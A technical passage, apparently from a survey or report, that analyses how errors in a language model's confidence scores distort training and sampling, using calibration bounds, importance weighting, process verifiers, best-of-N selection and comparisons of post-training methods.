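An error of 0.05 in confidence is nearly harmless when most proposals are good, but it can be serious when most are bad. Suppose that on a hard prompt one proposal in a hundred is correct with confidence 1, and the other 99 are wrong with confidence 0.05. The wrong ones then receive 83% of the weight. A quick test that removes hopeless outputs, such as checking that a program compiles, can therefore improve the guarantee more than a modestly better confidence score would.

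### Why a small ECE does not bound κ

Because ECE is an average, a rare group of outputs hardly affects it. Suppose a model gives 1% of its outputs a confidence of 10%, although only 0.1% of those are right, and its confidence in the rest is exact. ECE is then 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.001), or about 0.001, which would count as excellent. But the ratio of confidence to quality is 100 for the rare group and 1 for the others, so κ is 100.

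Whether this matters depends on how harmful the rare outputs are. Suppose the other 99% of outputs succeed 60% of the time. The rare group gets 0.17% of the weight under the proxy and 0.0017% under the ideal, so the overall error rate rises only from 40.0% to 40.1%. But if outputs in the rare group delete a user's files, training on confidence makes that harm about 100 times as frequent as it would be under the ideal. Here ECE is a good guide to the effect on the average error, and κ is a good guide to the effect on the rare harm.

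Measures of average error still give useful guarantees for decisions. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a decision maker who acts on stated probabilities. ECE limits how much this person could gain by first relabelling the probabilities, for any bounded proper scoring rule. That limit is additive and applies to acting on a forecast, whereas weighting by confidence changes which outputs a model will produce in future.

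The paper's main subject is *smooth calibration error*, a measure that changes only gradually when the predictions change. It can be tiny even when filtering by a fixed threshold gives the worst possible result. Suppose a model gives every right answer a confidence of 0.49 and every wrong answer 0.51, in equal numbers. Smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because moving every confidence by 0.01 would produce a perfectly calibrated 50%. But training only on outputs with confidence above 0.5 would keep all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. ECE is 0.51, which does reveal the failure. Weighting outputs by confidence would do little damage, since the wrong answers would get 51% of the weight instead of 50%.

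### Using confidence to choose what to check

Training directly on the proxy distribution builds the errors in confidence into the target. More samples can't remove this bias, because they bring the model closer to the proxy. A developer who can check the true quality of some outputs can instead use confidence to guide sampling and true quality to set the final weights.

In *importance weighting*, the developer draws outputs from the proxy distribution, checks their quality and gives each a weight proportional to q(y)/c(y). In the example with three programs, these weights are 0.89, 0.67 and 0.40. Multiplying the proxy shares by the weights and rescaling restores the ideal shares and returns the expected error to 0.329. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this technique across the sciences, from molecular simulation to climate research,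 where researchers often want to study one process but have samples from another.

Weighting the outputs increases variance, because a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. If the weights are scaled to average one over the proxy distribution, the effective size of n samples is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. That average equals the mean weight under the ideal distribution, and since no weight exceeds κ, the effective size is at least about n/κ.

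For the three programs, 100 checked outputs are guaranteed to be worth at least 45, and are actually worth about 95. If the developer instead drew the outputs from the original model and weighted them by quality, 100 checks would be worth about 83. So confidence makes the checks somewhat more efficient, and its errors don't bias the target.

Importance weighting is most vulnerable when the model has too little confidence in a good output. If the model is overconfident about a worthless program, the check gives that program a weight of zero, and only the check is wasted. But suppose confidence in program A, the best of the three, falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Fewer than 2 in 100 draws are then program A, each with a weight 120 times that of program B, and 100 checks are only about as useful as 3. If confidence falls to zero, the method never draws program A, and no number of samples can correct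 the result. Chen and colleagues call the first condition thin overlap, where the correction exists but can be very noisy, and the second missing support, where no correction exists.

Zhao and colleagues used importance weights in language-model training for the opposite purpose, to find bad outputs. As ordinary reinforcement learning makes bad outputs rarer, it has fewer chances to sample and suppress them. They trained a second model to propose low-reward outputs, used importance weights to correct for its choices, then trained the main model to make those outputs less likely. In a toy test with two-token outputs, where they could calculate the total probability of offensive words exactly, ordinary methods soon made little further progress, while theirs kept reducing that probability.

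Their correction requires the reward of every sampled output, which came from a learned reward model. The weights can therefore remove only the difference between the proposing model and the reward model's target, so any errors in the reward model's estimates of quality remain. Rescaling the weights to sum to one also introduces a small bias when the number of samples is finite.

*Metropolis–Hastings* sampling corrects the proxy by accepting or rejecting outputs instead of weighting them. It starts with one output and proposes a replacement from the proxy distribution. If the replacement has a higher ratio of quality to confidence, the method always accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old one. A move from program A to program C has an acceptance probability of 0.40/0.89 = 0.45, which is the lowest possible value, 1/κ. After enough steps,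 the outputs follow the ideal distribution.

In *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability*, Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm around this correction. It approaches a demanding target through a series of easier ones. At each stage, it fits a model to the latest samples and uses the model to propose new ones. The fitted model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it doesn't make the target's outputs too rare. It can make them rarer by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of training samples, and even this limit need not hold on a very small set of outputs. Under this condition, the algorithm needs only polynomially many samples, while plain importance weighting or rejection sampling could need exponentially many.

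This is the most favourable case for the view that a proxy is good enough if its error stays within a bounded factor, but it depends on knowing the true cost of every output considered. The guarantee also doesn't yet cover language models. For these, Awasthi and colleagues offer only qualitative evidence, from fine-tuning GPT-2 on small scheduling and network-design problems with a simplified version of the algorithm.

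### Averages instead of the worst case

An obvious objection to κ is that a single pair of outputs determines it, however rarely the model produces them. *Chi-squared divergence* measures the typical error instead:

χ² = Σ P_c(y)² / P_q(y) − 1

The χ² divergence is the average squared ratio of the proxy distribution to the ideal one, minus one, with the average taken over the ideal distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected loss under the proxy exceeds the ideal loss by at most √χ² × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss under the ideal distribution.

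For the three programs, χ² is 0.078 and σ is 0.208, so confidence adds at most 0.058 to the ideal error of 0.329. The resulting limit of 0.387 is close to the actual error of 0.381. This limit also proves that weighting by confidence gives a lower error than no weighting in this example, which the bounds from κ could not prove. In the case with an ECE of 0.001, χ² is only 0.16 although κ is 100, and the bound correctly limits the rise in the average error to 0.1 percentage points.

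The chi-squared bound is reliable only if the estimate of χ² is accurate, which requires quality scores for a representative sample. Rare outputs with very high ratios contribute a lot to χ² but may not appear in the sample. Worthless outputs with positive confidence make χ² infinite too, so a developer still has to set them aside. Both χ² and κ can also grow quickly with output length.

### Weights that are accurate for groups

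Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) use an argument from cryptography in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* to show that no efficient algorithm can, in general, learn an accurate weight for every individual output from samples alone. A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The correct weights are all 1 if the samples are truly random, but enormous if they come from the generator. An efficient algorithm that sees only samples can't tell which case it is in, so it can't assign the right weights.

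They instead require accuracy for a chosen collection of groups, which for a language model might be subjects, answer lengths or programming languages. The paper is theoretical and doesn't study language models, but its setting matches training on proposals fairly closely, with the model's proposals as one distribution and the ideal distribution as the other. When a checker can mark answers right or wrong, the proposals that pass are a sample from the ideal distribution. A developer could therefore learn weights from a checked sample and apply them to many more unchecked outputs.

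A method can get the average weight right for each group and still give individual proposals the wrong weights. Suppose half of the algebra proposals have a true weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, but the method swaps these weights. The average for algebra is still 1, so a check on the average passes, even though training would favour the worse half.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore require *sandwiching bounds*. For every group, the average of the assigned weights over ideal samples must be at least the average of the true weights over proposals, and at most the average of the true weights over ideal samples. In the algebra example, these bounds are 1 and 1.25. The ideal distribution draws three-quarters of its samples from the better half, so the reversed weights average 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75 over ideal samples, which is below the lower bound. The paper proves that a well-known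 earlier method, which matches group averages while staying as close as possible to the original distribution, can violate either bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

Multicalibration prevents such failures. The method divides all outputs into cells and weights every output in a cell by the cell's share of the ideal distribution divided by its share of the proposals. It requires each chosen group to make up nearly the same fraction of the cell under both distributions. If algebra answers in a cell with weight 1.5 should have weight 0.5, algebra makes up a smaller fraction of the cell under the ideal distribution than among the proposals, and the algorithm has to split the cell. The number of cells needed doesn't depend on how many groups the developer wants to protect, but the algorithm needs a learning method that can detect when a group's fractions differ.

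If the fractions in each cell agree to within α, the sandwiching bounds hold with an error of at most 3α(1 + χ²)/r, where r is the group's share of the ideal distribution and χ² is the divergence between the reweighted distribution and the proposals. This replaces the worst-case factor with an average, but the guarantee weakens for small groups. With α = 0.01 and χ² = 0.2, the error is at most 0.36 when r = 0.1 and at most 3.6 when r = 0.01. A bound of 3.6 is too large to be useful when typical weights are close to 1.

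## How the error grows with output length, selection strength and repeated rounds

The bounds on training loss are useful only while the calibration factor κ, the largest ratio of confidence to quality divided by the smallest, stays small. A small error in confidence can become large over a long solution, under strong selection or after many rounds of training. How quickly it grows depends on how the developer computes and uses the confidence score.

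### Errors that multiply from token to token

A sequence probability has one factor per token, so errors in those factors multiply. If the calibration factor for each token is 1 + ε, the factor for an output of H tokens can reach (1 + ε)^H. For 500 tokens, this limit is 1.6 when ε is 0.001 and 145 when ε is 0.01. If the ideal error rate is 10%, then by the odds formula the actual error rate could be as high as 15% with a factor of 1.6 and 94% with a factor of 145.

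This worst case requires every error to be in the same direction. If each token's error is 1% up or down at random, the errors largely cancel, and a typical 500-token output is off by a factor of about 1.25. In their survey of density ratios, Chen and colleagues warn against assuming this slower growth. Errors in the logarithm add up along the sequence, but they need not be independent, and a language model's errors often aren't. For instance, models tend to be more certain of digits and symbols than of ordinary words, so each formula in a solution tends to inflate its confidence score.

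Even independent errors do damage once they are large enough. The survey shows that if the steps are independent and alike, the chi-squared divergence χ² after H steps satisfies

1 + χ²(H) = (1 + χ²(1))^H

Random errors of 1% per token give a χ² of 0.05 after 500 tokens, which is harmless, but errors of 10% give a χ² of about 144. If a developer used importance weights to correct the scores at the 10% error rate, 100 checked outputs would have an effective sample size of less than one.

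Length doesn't multiply the error in answer-level confidence or P(True), because each gives the whole output one number instead of a factor for each token. Both can still be wrong about long outputs. Length normalisation reduces a 145-fold distortion to 1.01-fold, but it shrinks real differences just as much, so an output that deserved 145 times the weight of another would get only 1% more.

### Why scoring every step can be worse than scoring the result

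Errors can also build up when the score is not a product of per-token factors, if the developer applies it at every step. Scoring each step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model picks an acceptable option half the time at each one. Only about one complete solution in a million would be acceptable throughout, but a sampler that could judge each step as it went would need about two attempts per step. A *process verifier* is a model that scores partial outputs for this purpose.

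*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of small errors in these scores. The ideal score for a partial output is its *value*, the average weight of the finished output when the base model completes it. If a sampler picks each next token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the partial output with that token added, its finished outputs follow the target distribution exactly. The paper assumes that every learned value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, above or below, which is like a bound on κ applied to partial outputs.

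In the paper's simplest example, the base model writes the letters "a", "b" and "c" at random, and the target forbids "c", so "a" and "b" should be equally common. The learned values are exact except for partial outputs ending in "a", which they overrate by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the sampler writes "a" 52.4% of the time at every position. The total variation distance between its outputs and the target grows from 0.02 for one letter to about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000.

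The values for finished outputs are never off by more than 10% in this example. If the sampler drew complete strings and weighted them once by their final value, only the last letter's error would count, and the total variation would stay at 0.02 for any length. The damage comes from rescaling the probabilities at every step. Let V_h be the learned value after h tokens, and S_h the average learned value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The sampler produces an output y with probability

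π(y) × (V₁ / S₀) × (V₂ / S₁) × … × (V_H / S_{H−1})

True values satisfy V_h = S_h, because the value of a partial output is the average value of its continuations. Each V then cancels the S in the next fraction, and only V_H / S₀ remains. Learned values may not satisfy this condition, and then each step leaves a factor V_h / S_h. In the example, the factor is 1.1/1.05 = 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 = 0.952 after a b, so the excess weight on strings with many a's grows with length.

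Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the learned values are within a factor k of the true ones, the total variation is at most H√(2 log k), where H is the output length in tokens. If the learned values also satisfy the averaging condition, the bound is √(2 log k) at any length. For an error of 0.1%, the second bound is 0.045, while the first exceeds 1 from 23 tokens onward and is then uninformative, because total variation can't exceed 1. The first bound is pessimistic. The paper's separate limit on KL divergence implies a total variation of at most 0.71 for 500 tokens, which would still be a large distortion.

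One way to guarantee the averaging condition is to define the values as the ratio of a second language model's token probabilities to the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this guarantee explains why such implicit values worked better for guiding individual tokens in earlier experiments. But implicit values may be harder to learn.

### A sampler that can go back

The paper's other remedy keeps the imperfect values but lets the sampler delete tokens. At each step, the algorithm, called VGB, either adds a token or removes the last one. It adds a given token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the longer text, and it backtracks with probability proportional to the value of the current text. (In the version the paper analyses, it also stays put half the time.)

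Backtracking makes the errors cancel because, in the long run, the walk moves from a partial output to a longer one as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to π × V for the longer text. A finished output has only one neighbour, the text without its last token, so the time the walk spends there depends only on the finished output's own π × V and is proportional to it. If the final value is exact, finished outputs appear in the right proportions, and errors in the intermediate values affect only how much time the walk spends on unfinished text.

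If the final scores are exact and all the other values are within a factor of 1 + ε, the algorithm gets as close to the target as the user wants. For an output of H tokens, a run takes about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may end on unfinished text, so the user may have to repeat it on the order of H times, which brings the total to roughly H³. A modified walk reduces this to H². For 500 tokens, even H² is 250,000 steps, compared with 500 for ordinary generation. Sampling complete outputs and rejecting bad ones can take exponentially long.

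The requirement for exact final scores matters most for training on confidence. A developer with unit tests can meet it, but a developer with only the model's confidence can't, and no sampler can then reach the true target. For this case the paper proves a weaker result, which requires the ratio of learned to true value, and its inverse, to each average at most 1 + ε over the target distribution. Then, for all but a share δ of the target distribution, the sampler's probability of producing an output is lower than the target's by at most a factor of 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. With H = 500, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is about 290,000. It grows in proportion to output length instead of exponentially, but it is still too large to guarantee good output.

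Weaker measures of error aren't enough, because they can be small even when the learned values guide the sampler poorly. Suppose exactly one string of 32 binary digits is correct, and the learned value is zero for every partial output up to the halfway point. The true values there are at most 1/65,536, so the additive error is tiny. But the sampler gets no guidance for the first 16 digits and has to guess among 65,536 possibilities. The average error on the base model's samples can be equally uninformative, since the base model may seldom produce the partial outputs that are likely under the target, and errors on those outputs then hardly affect the average.

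The paper's most detailed experiment used a small language model trained on balanced brackets. The researchers gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, which it rarely completed correctly. They trained a value function on 10,000 of the model's completions, marked right or wrong, then drew 3,000 completions with each method. In the table, best-of-N per token means trying N candidates for each token and keeping the one with the highest learned value.

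| Method | Correct | Distinct correct endings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Values applied token by token | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 per token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 per token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |

Backtracking corrected most of the token-by-token sampler's mistakes without losing variety, but it took more than 20 times as many steps. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, eliminated much of that increase. But among correct endings, only the version without momentum had bracket positions closer to the target than the token-by-token sampler's.

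Results on real text were more modest. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking matched the target's distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling did, but the two methods were about equal in the types of object and the number of distinct cases. The experiments also stopped the algorithm at the first finished output, which the proof doesn't cover. None of the tests used a model's confidence as the value, so they show that backtracking can limit the effect of errors in a learned score, but not that confidence is accurate enough to be used as that score.

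### Raising confidence to a power

Stronger selection can also compound an error. Suppose a developer weights outputs by confidence to the power t, so that a higher t favours confident outputs more strongly. If the ratio of confidence to quality varies by a factor of κ, the ratio of their t-th powers varies by a factor of κ^t. A factor of 2 becomes 32 at t = 5 and about a million at t = 20.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty β for moving away from the original model sets the power t, as it did for sharpening. If the reward is the logarithm of confidence, t is 1/β. If the reward is confidence itself, the weights are e^(c/β), and an additive error of up to ε in confidence can distort them by a factor of e^(2ε/β). For ε = 0.05, this factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. It stays finite even when some outputs are worthless, because an output with a reward of zero still has some weight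 in the ideal distribution.

The three programs from the earlier example, A, B and C, which fail 20%, 60% and 80% of their tests, show what happens as the power increases. The model's confidence in A and B is still 0.9 and 0.6, but suppose its confidence in C, the worst program, is now 0.95 instead of 0.5.

| Power t | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected error | Expected error with true quality as the weight |
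|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 0.427 | 0.329 |
| 5 | 62% | 5% | 33% | 0.416 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 59% | 1% | 40% | 0.445 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 46% | under 0.1% | 54% | 0.525 | 0.200 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Mild selection helps because the model is correctly less confident in B, a poor program, than in A. Each increase of one in t divides B's weight relative to A's by 1.5, so B's weight soon becomes negligible. The model is wrongly more confident in C than in A, but only slightly, so each increase multiplies C's weight relative to A's by just 1.06. After B is gone, raising t further only continues the slow shift of weight from A to C, and C overtakes A at about t = 17.

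This is the covariance condition for sharpening again, with log confidence in place of log probability. Higher confidence goes with higher quality across all three programs at first, but with lower quality between the two that remain. The average log confidence never falls as t rises, so the developer can't use it to detect when quality starts to decline. The developer has to check the quality of some outputs to find the best t, which is about 4 in this example.

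A large κ^t doesn't guarantee this harm. With the original confidence of 0.5 for C, κ was 2.22, so κ⁵ is 54. The expected error at t = 5 is still only 0.240, close to the 0.208 from selecting on true quality, and both approach 0.2 as t increases. In the limit, the result depends only on the quality of the output with the highest confidence. If that output is good, strong selection removes the effect of confidence errors lower in the ranking.

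### How much harm best-of-N can do

Best-of-N sampling has a built-in limit on harm that holds however bad the scores are. The selected output must be one of the N candidates, and the chance that a particular output y appears among them is at most N × π(y). Selection therefore can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. For any loss that is never negative,

expected loss under best-of-N ≤ N × expected loss under the base model

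If the base model writes code that deletes a user's files once in a million outputs, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs will do so at most 16 times in a million, even if such code always scores highest. For common errors, the limit quickly becomes useless as the number of candidates grows. The three programs have an expected error of 0.44 without selection, so the limit is 0.88 for two candidates and above 1 for three.

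The limit applies to choosing once among complete outputs. A sampler that chooses the best of N candidates at every token can make an output of H tokens up to N^H times as likely. In the bracket experiment, increasing the candidates per token from 2 to 8 raised accuracy from 38.1% to 97.5%, but increasing them to 32 lowered it to 92.6%. The number of distinct correct endings fell from 109 with 2 candidates to 18 with 8 and 1 with 32.

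Choosing the highest-value token at every step can fail even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with binary strings, in which a string starting with 1 always earns a small reward, and a string starting with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros and nothing otherwise. For 20 digits, the small reward is 0.002 and the chance of the large one after starting with 0 is 0.001. The first digit 1 therefore has the higher value, and a sampler that always picks the highest value earns 0.002. A sampler that picks each digit in proportion to its probability times its value earns at least 1/3 on average, because once it has started with 0, it picks only digits that can still lead to the large reward.

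Adding candidates also brings diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, if quality is normally distributed, the best of N outputs is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, even when the score ranks them perfectly. The actual figures are about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 gains at most 0.7 standard deviations, while the upper bound on harm rises tenfold.

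Choosing from more candidates with an imperfect score can lower the quality of the chosen answer, depending on where the score's errors lie. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation 0.5, best-of-N gets half the gain that a perfect score would give at every N, so more candidates never hurt. Quality declines as N grows when the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as when a model is confident in a wrong answer. In the GSM8K tests by Huang and colleagues, the chosen answers' scores kept rising with N even after accuracy had begun to fall.

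In their theory, a better choice of N solves only part of this problem. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is about as good as any method can be if the base model gives reasonable probability to every output that a good model would produce. If this holds only on average, best-of-N can do worse than other methods. There are also problems on which every algorithm loses at least 0.09 in expected quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the coverage coefficient is 50 and the typical score error is 0.05.

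A simple precaution is to weaken the selection with *soft best-of-N*, which picks one of the N candidates at random, with higher chances for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on how much ordinary best-of-N can lose, which grows with the reward model's largest error. The soft version has a tighter bound when selection is exploiting such errors. A tighter bound doesn't prove a better result, but in the paper's experiments with a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N could over-optimise the score, and the soft version helped to limit this.

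### Repeating the loop

When the developer trains for several rounds and scores each new set of proposals with the same frozen model, every round multiplies the current distribution by the same confidence scores. If each round reaches its target, K rounds turn the starting distribution π(y) into one proportional to π(y) × c(y)^K. This equals a single round at power t = K, so the calibration factor can reach κ^K. For the three programs, five rounds give the error of 0.416 and twenty rounds give 0.525.

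Best-of-N selection compounds faster. Choosing the best of 10, training the model to reproduce that choice, and then choosing the best of 10 again is equivalent to choosing the best of 100. After four rounds, it is equivalent to choosing the best of 10,000, and a harmful output can become at most 10,000 times as frequent as it was at the start. With a fixed pass mark, such as keeping every output with confidence above 0.8, the first round removes all the outputs that fail, and later rounds remove nothing if the scores don't change.

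The error's growth also depends on what training holds fixed. Training again on the first batch with the same weights only brings the model closer to the same target. A penalty for moving away from the original model keeps t at 1/β however long training continues. If the developer instead measures the penalty from the latest model each round, the powers add up, and t reaches K/β after K rounds.

Rescoring with the updated model can be much worse than reusing the old scores. If confidence is the model's own probability for an output, weighting by it squares the probabilities in every round, so the original probabilities are raised to the power 2 after one round, 4 after two and 16 after four. In the earlier example, where a wrong output has probability 0.30 and two correct ones have 0.25 each, accuracy rises to 58% in the first round, then falls to 49%, 32% and 10% in the next three. The same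 happens with answer-level confidence, because each round of training makes the most common answer more common, and the model then gives it an even higher score.

Rescoring helps if the new scores correct the old mistakes. In the example with three programs, suppose the first round uses the confidence of 0.95 for program C, but the updated model then lowers it to the original 0.5. After five rounds the expected error is 0.250, compared with 0.416 if the wrong score stays. Even if the new scores are no more accurate, errors that vary at random between rounds partly cancel, as they do between tokens. Errors are unlikely to be independent in this way when a model scores answers using the same learned patterns that produced them, but they might be with new test results or a separately trained judge.

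Each round also uses a finite batch, which can miss a rare correct answer. If training then removes that answer from the model's output, a better score in the next round can't restore it. In practice, training seldom lowers a probability to zero, but an answer made a thousand times rarer may take thousands of samples to find again. A developer can reduce this risk by drawing some proposals from the original model in every round.

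## Whether calibration survives post-training

Most models that write and score proposals have been through post-training, so a base model's calibration is useful only if that training preserves it. GPT-4 became the standard example of a model that lost its calibration. Later comparisons show that whether calibration survives depends on the training method, and on whether researchers measure confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples or the model's own statements.

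In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. Confidence was the token probability of each answer letter, so the plots cover every answer option, not just the most probable one. These probabilities generally matched the chance of being correct before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

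The plots don't separate the effects of the stages of post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects people's preferences. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Post-training can therefore improve a model's proposals while making its token probabilities a worse guide to their quality.

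### What a reward for being right does to probabilities

Suppose a model is given many yes/no questions that it can't tell apart, and the right answer is "yes" for 60% of them. If the model answers "yes" with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. The expected reward is highest when p is 1, whereas the expected log loss is lowest when p is 0.6.

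| Probability of "yes" | Expected reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.848 |
| 1 | 0.600 | infinite |

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on example answers with log loss, so it has the same optimum as pretraining. Reward training moves the model towards always answering "yes". The model's token probability and answer-level confidence both approach 100%, but the model is right only 60% of the time.

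The two methods also differ in how they approach the optimum. Under log loss, the push on the log-odds of "yes" is 0.6 − p, which is zero at p = 0.6 and negative above it. Under the reward, the push is 0.2p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In large groups this changes the push to 0.2√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 that is ten times the original push, so the probability keeps rising when it would otherwise have almost stopped.

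A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the effect. If the original model answered "yes" 60% of the time, that probability rises to about 92% with a penalty weight β of 0.1, and to more than 99.99% with a weight of 0.02.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs with one marked as better. It uses log loss, but to fit the probability that one output is preferred to the other. In the example, "yes" is the better answer in 60% of pairs. At the optimum, the odds of "yes" have grown by a factor of 1.5^(1/β), where β again limits movement away from the original model. For β = 0.05, the factor is about 3,300 and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9998. The trained model fits the 60% preference correctly, but its probability of outputting "yes" is far too high.

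Scoring can also discourage a model from admitting uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to whole solutions in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer against a known solution or test. The paper claims that, unless training explicitly encourages variety, every optimal model gives all its probability to one correct solution. This is too strong, because the reward depends only on the total probability of correct solutions. A model that divides its probability equally among ten correct solutions gets the same reward. Each solution then has a sequence probability of only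 10%, while answer-level confidence is 100%.

If a model always gets a question right, 100% confidence is calibrated. Such confidence becomes a problem on new questions. A small change to a question can change the right answer, but Ma and colleagues point out that a model with extreme probabilities tends to stay almost certain of its old output.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning for one, GRPO for another and DPO for the third. Four of the seven test tasks required choosing a label, such as the topic of a news article, and confidence was the label's probability relative to the other permitted labels. The other three were GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without retrieved documents. For these, confidence was a form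 of P(True), the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judged its own answer. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning was much better on both measures of confidence. ECE fell slightly under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration after such training than that reinforcement learning damages a calibrated base model. The DPO comparison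 is also weak because the worse output in each pair of answers on GSM8K and TriviaQA was an empty string, so the model could not learn from those pairs how right and wrong solutions differ.

The results for TriviaQA without documents resemble the worked example. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and the middle groups show the contrast.

| Group, from least to most confident | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: accuracy |
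|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.00 | 30% | 0.31 | 23% |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 44% | 0.46 | 44% |
| Sixth | 0.96 | 67% | 0.64 | 64% |
| Seventh | 1.00 | 79% | 0.78 | 81% |

GRPO rewarded the model for giving the right verdict on its own answers. In a group where 44% of the answers were right, "No" was the better single verdict for the whole group, and the model gave "Yes" a probability of 1%. In a group where 67% were right, "Yes" was the better verdict, and its probability rose to 96%. The training made confidence more extreme in both directions, which left the model severely underconfident about many of its answers.

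Such extreme scores can still be useful for training. Based on the averages for all ten groups, weighting the GRPO model's TriviaQA answers by confidence would raise the correct share from 54% to about 85%. Using the supervised model's calibrated confidence would raise its share from 53% to about 73%. The GRPO scores work almost like a filter that drops any answer less than 50% likely to be right. This filter removes half of the answers, about 24% of which are correct. Much of the gain could come from pooling easy and hard questions.

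Changing the confidence threshold has little effect on this filter, because few answers get an intermediate score. The starting model's scores were similarly extreme, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA answers below the threshold only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

Xie and colleagues also tested GLM-4-9B, an open post-trained model, without training it further. Its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated on the four labelling tasks, with an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086. When it judged its own answers, its ECE was higher, between 0.137 and 0.315. Google's Gemma 3 4B had an ECE between 0.154 and 0.357 on the labelling tasks.

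### When the answer follows written reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the University of Southern California, compares supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on smaller training sets of 500 examples. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, some on CommonsenseQA and others on OpenAI's content-moderation data, where the task is to decide whether a prompt is safe. They also tested the models on a related dataset for each task, OpenBookQA and XSTest, that was not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final decision. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

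| Test | Accuracy: start | Supervised | GRPO | ECE: start | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.4% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| XSTest | 80.9% | 86.2% | 87.8% | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 |

In all 12 combinations of model size and test, the starting model had the highest ECE and supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest. GRPO had a lower ECE than the starting model mainly because it was more accurate. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, and GRPO's ECE was close to its error rate in every case. On OpenAI Moderation, for example, both were 11.0%.

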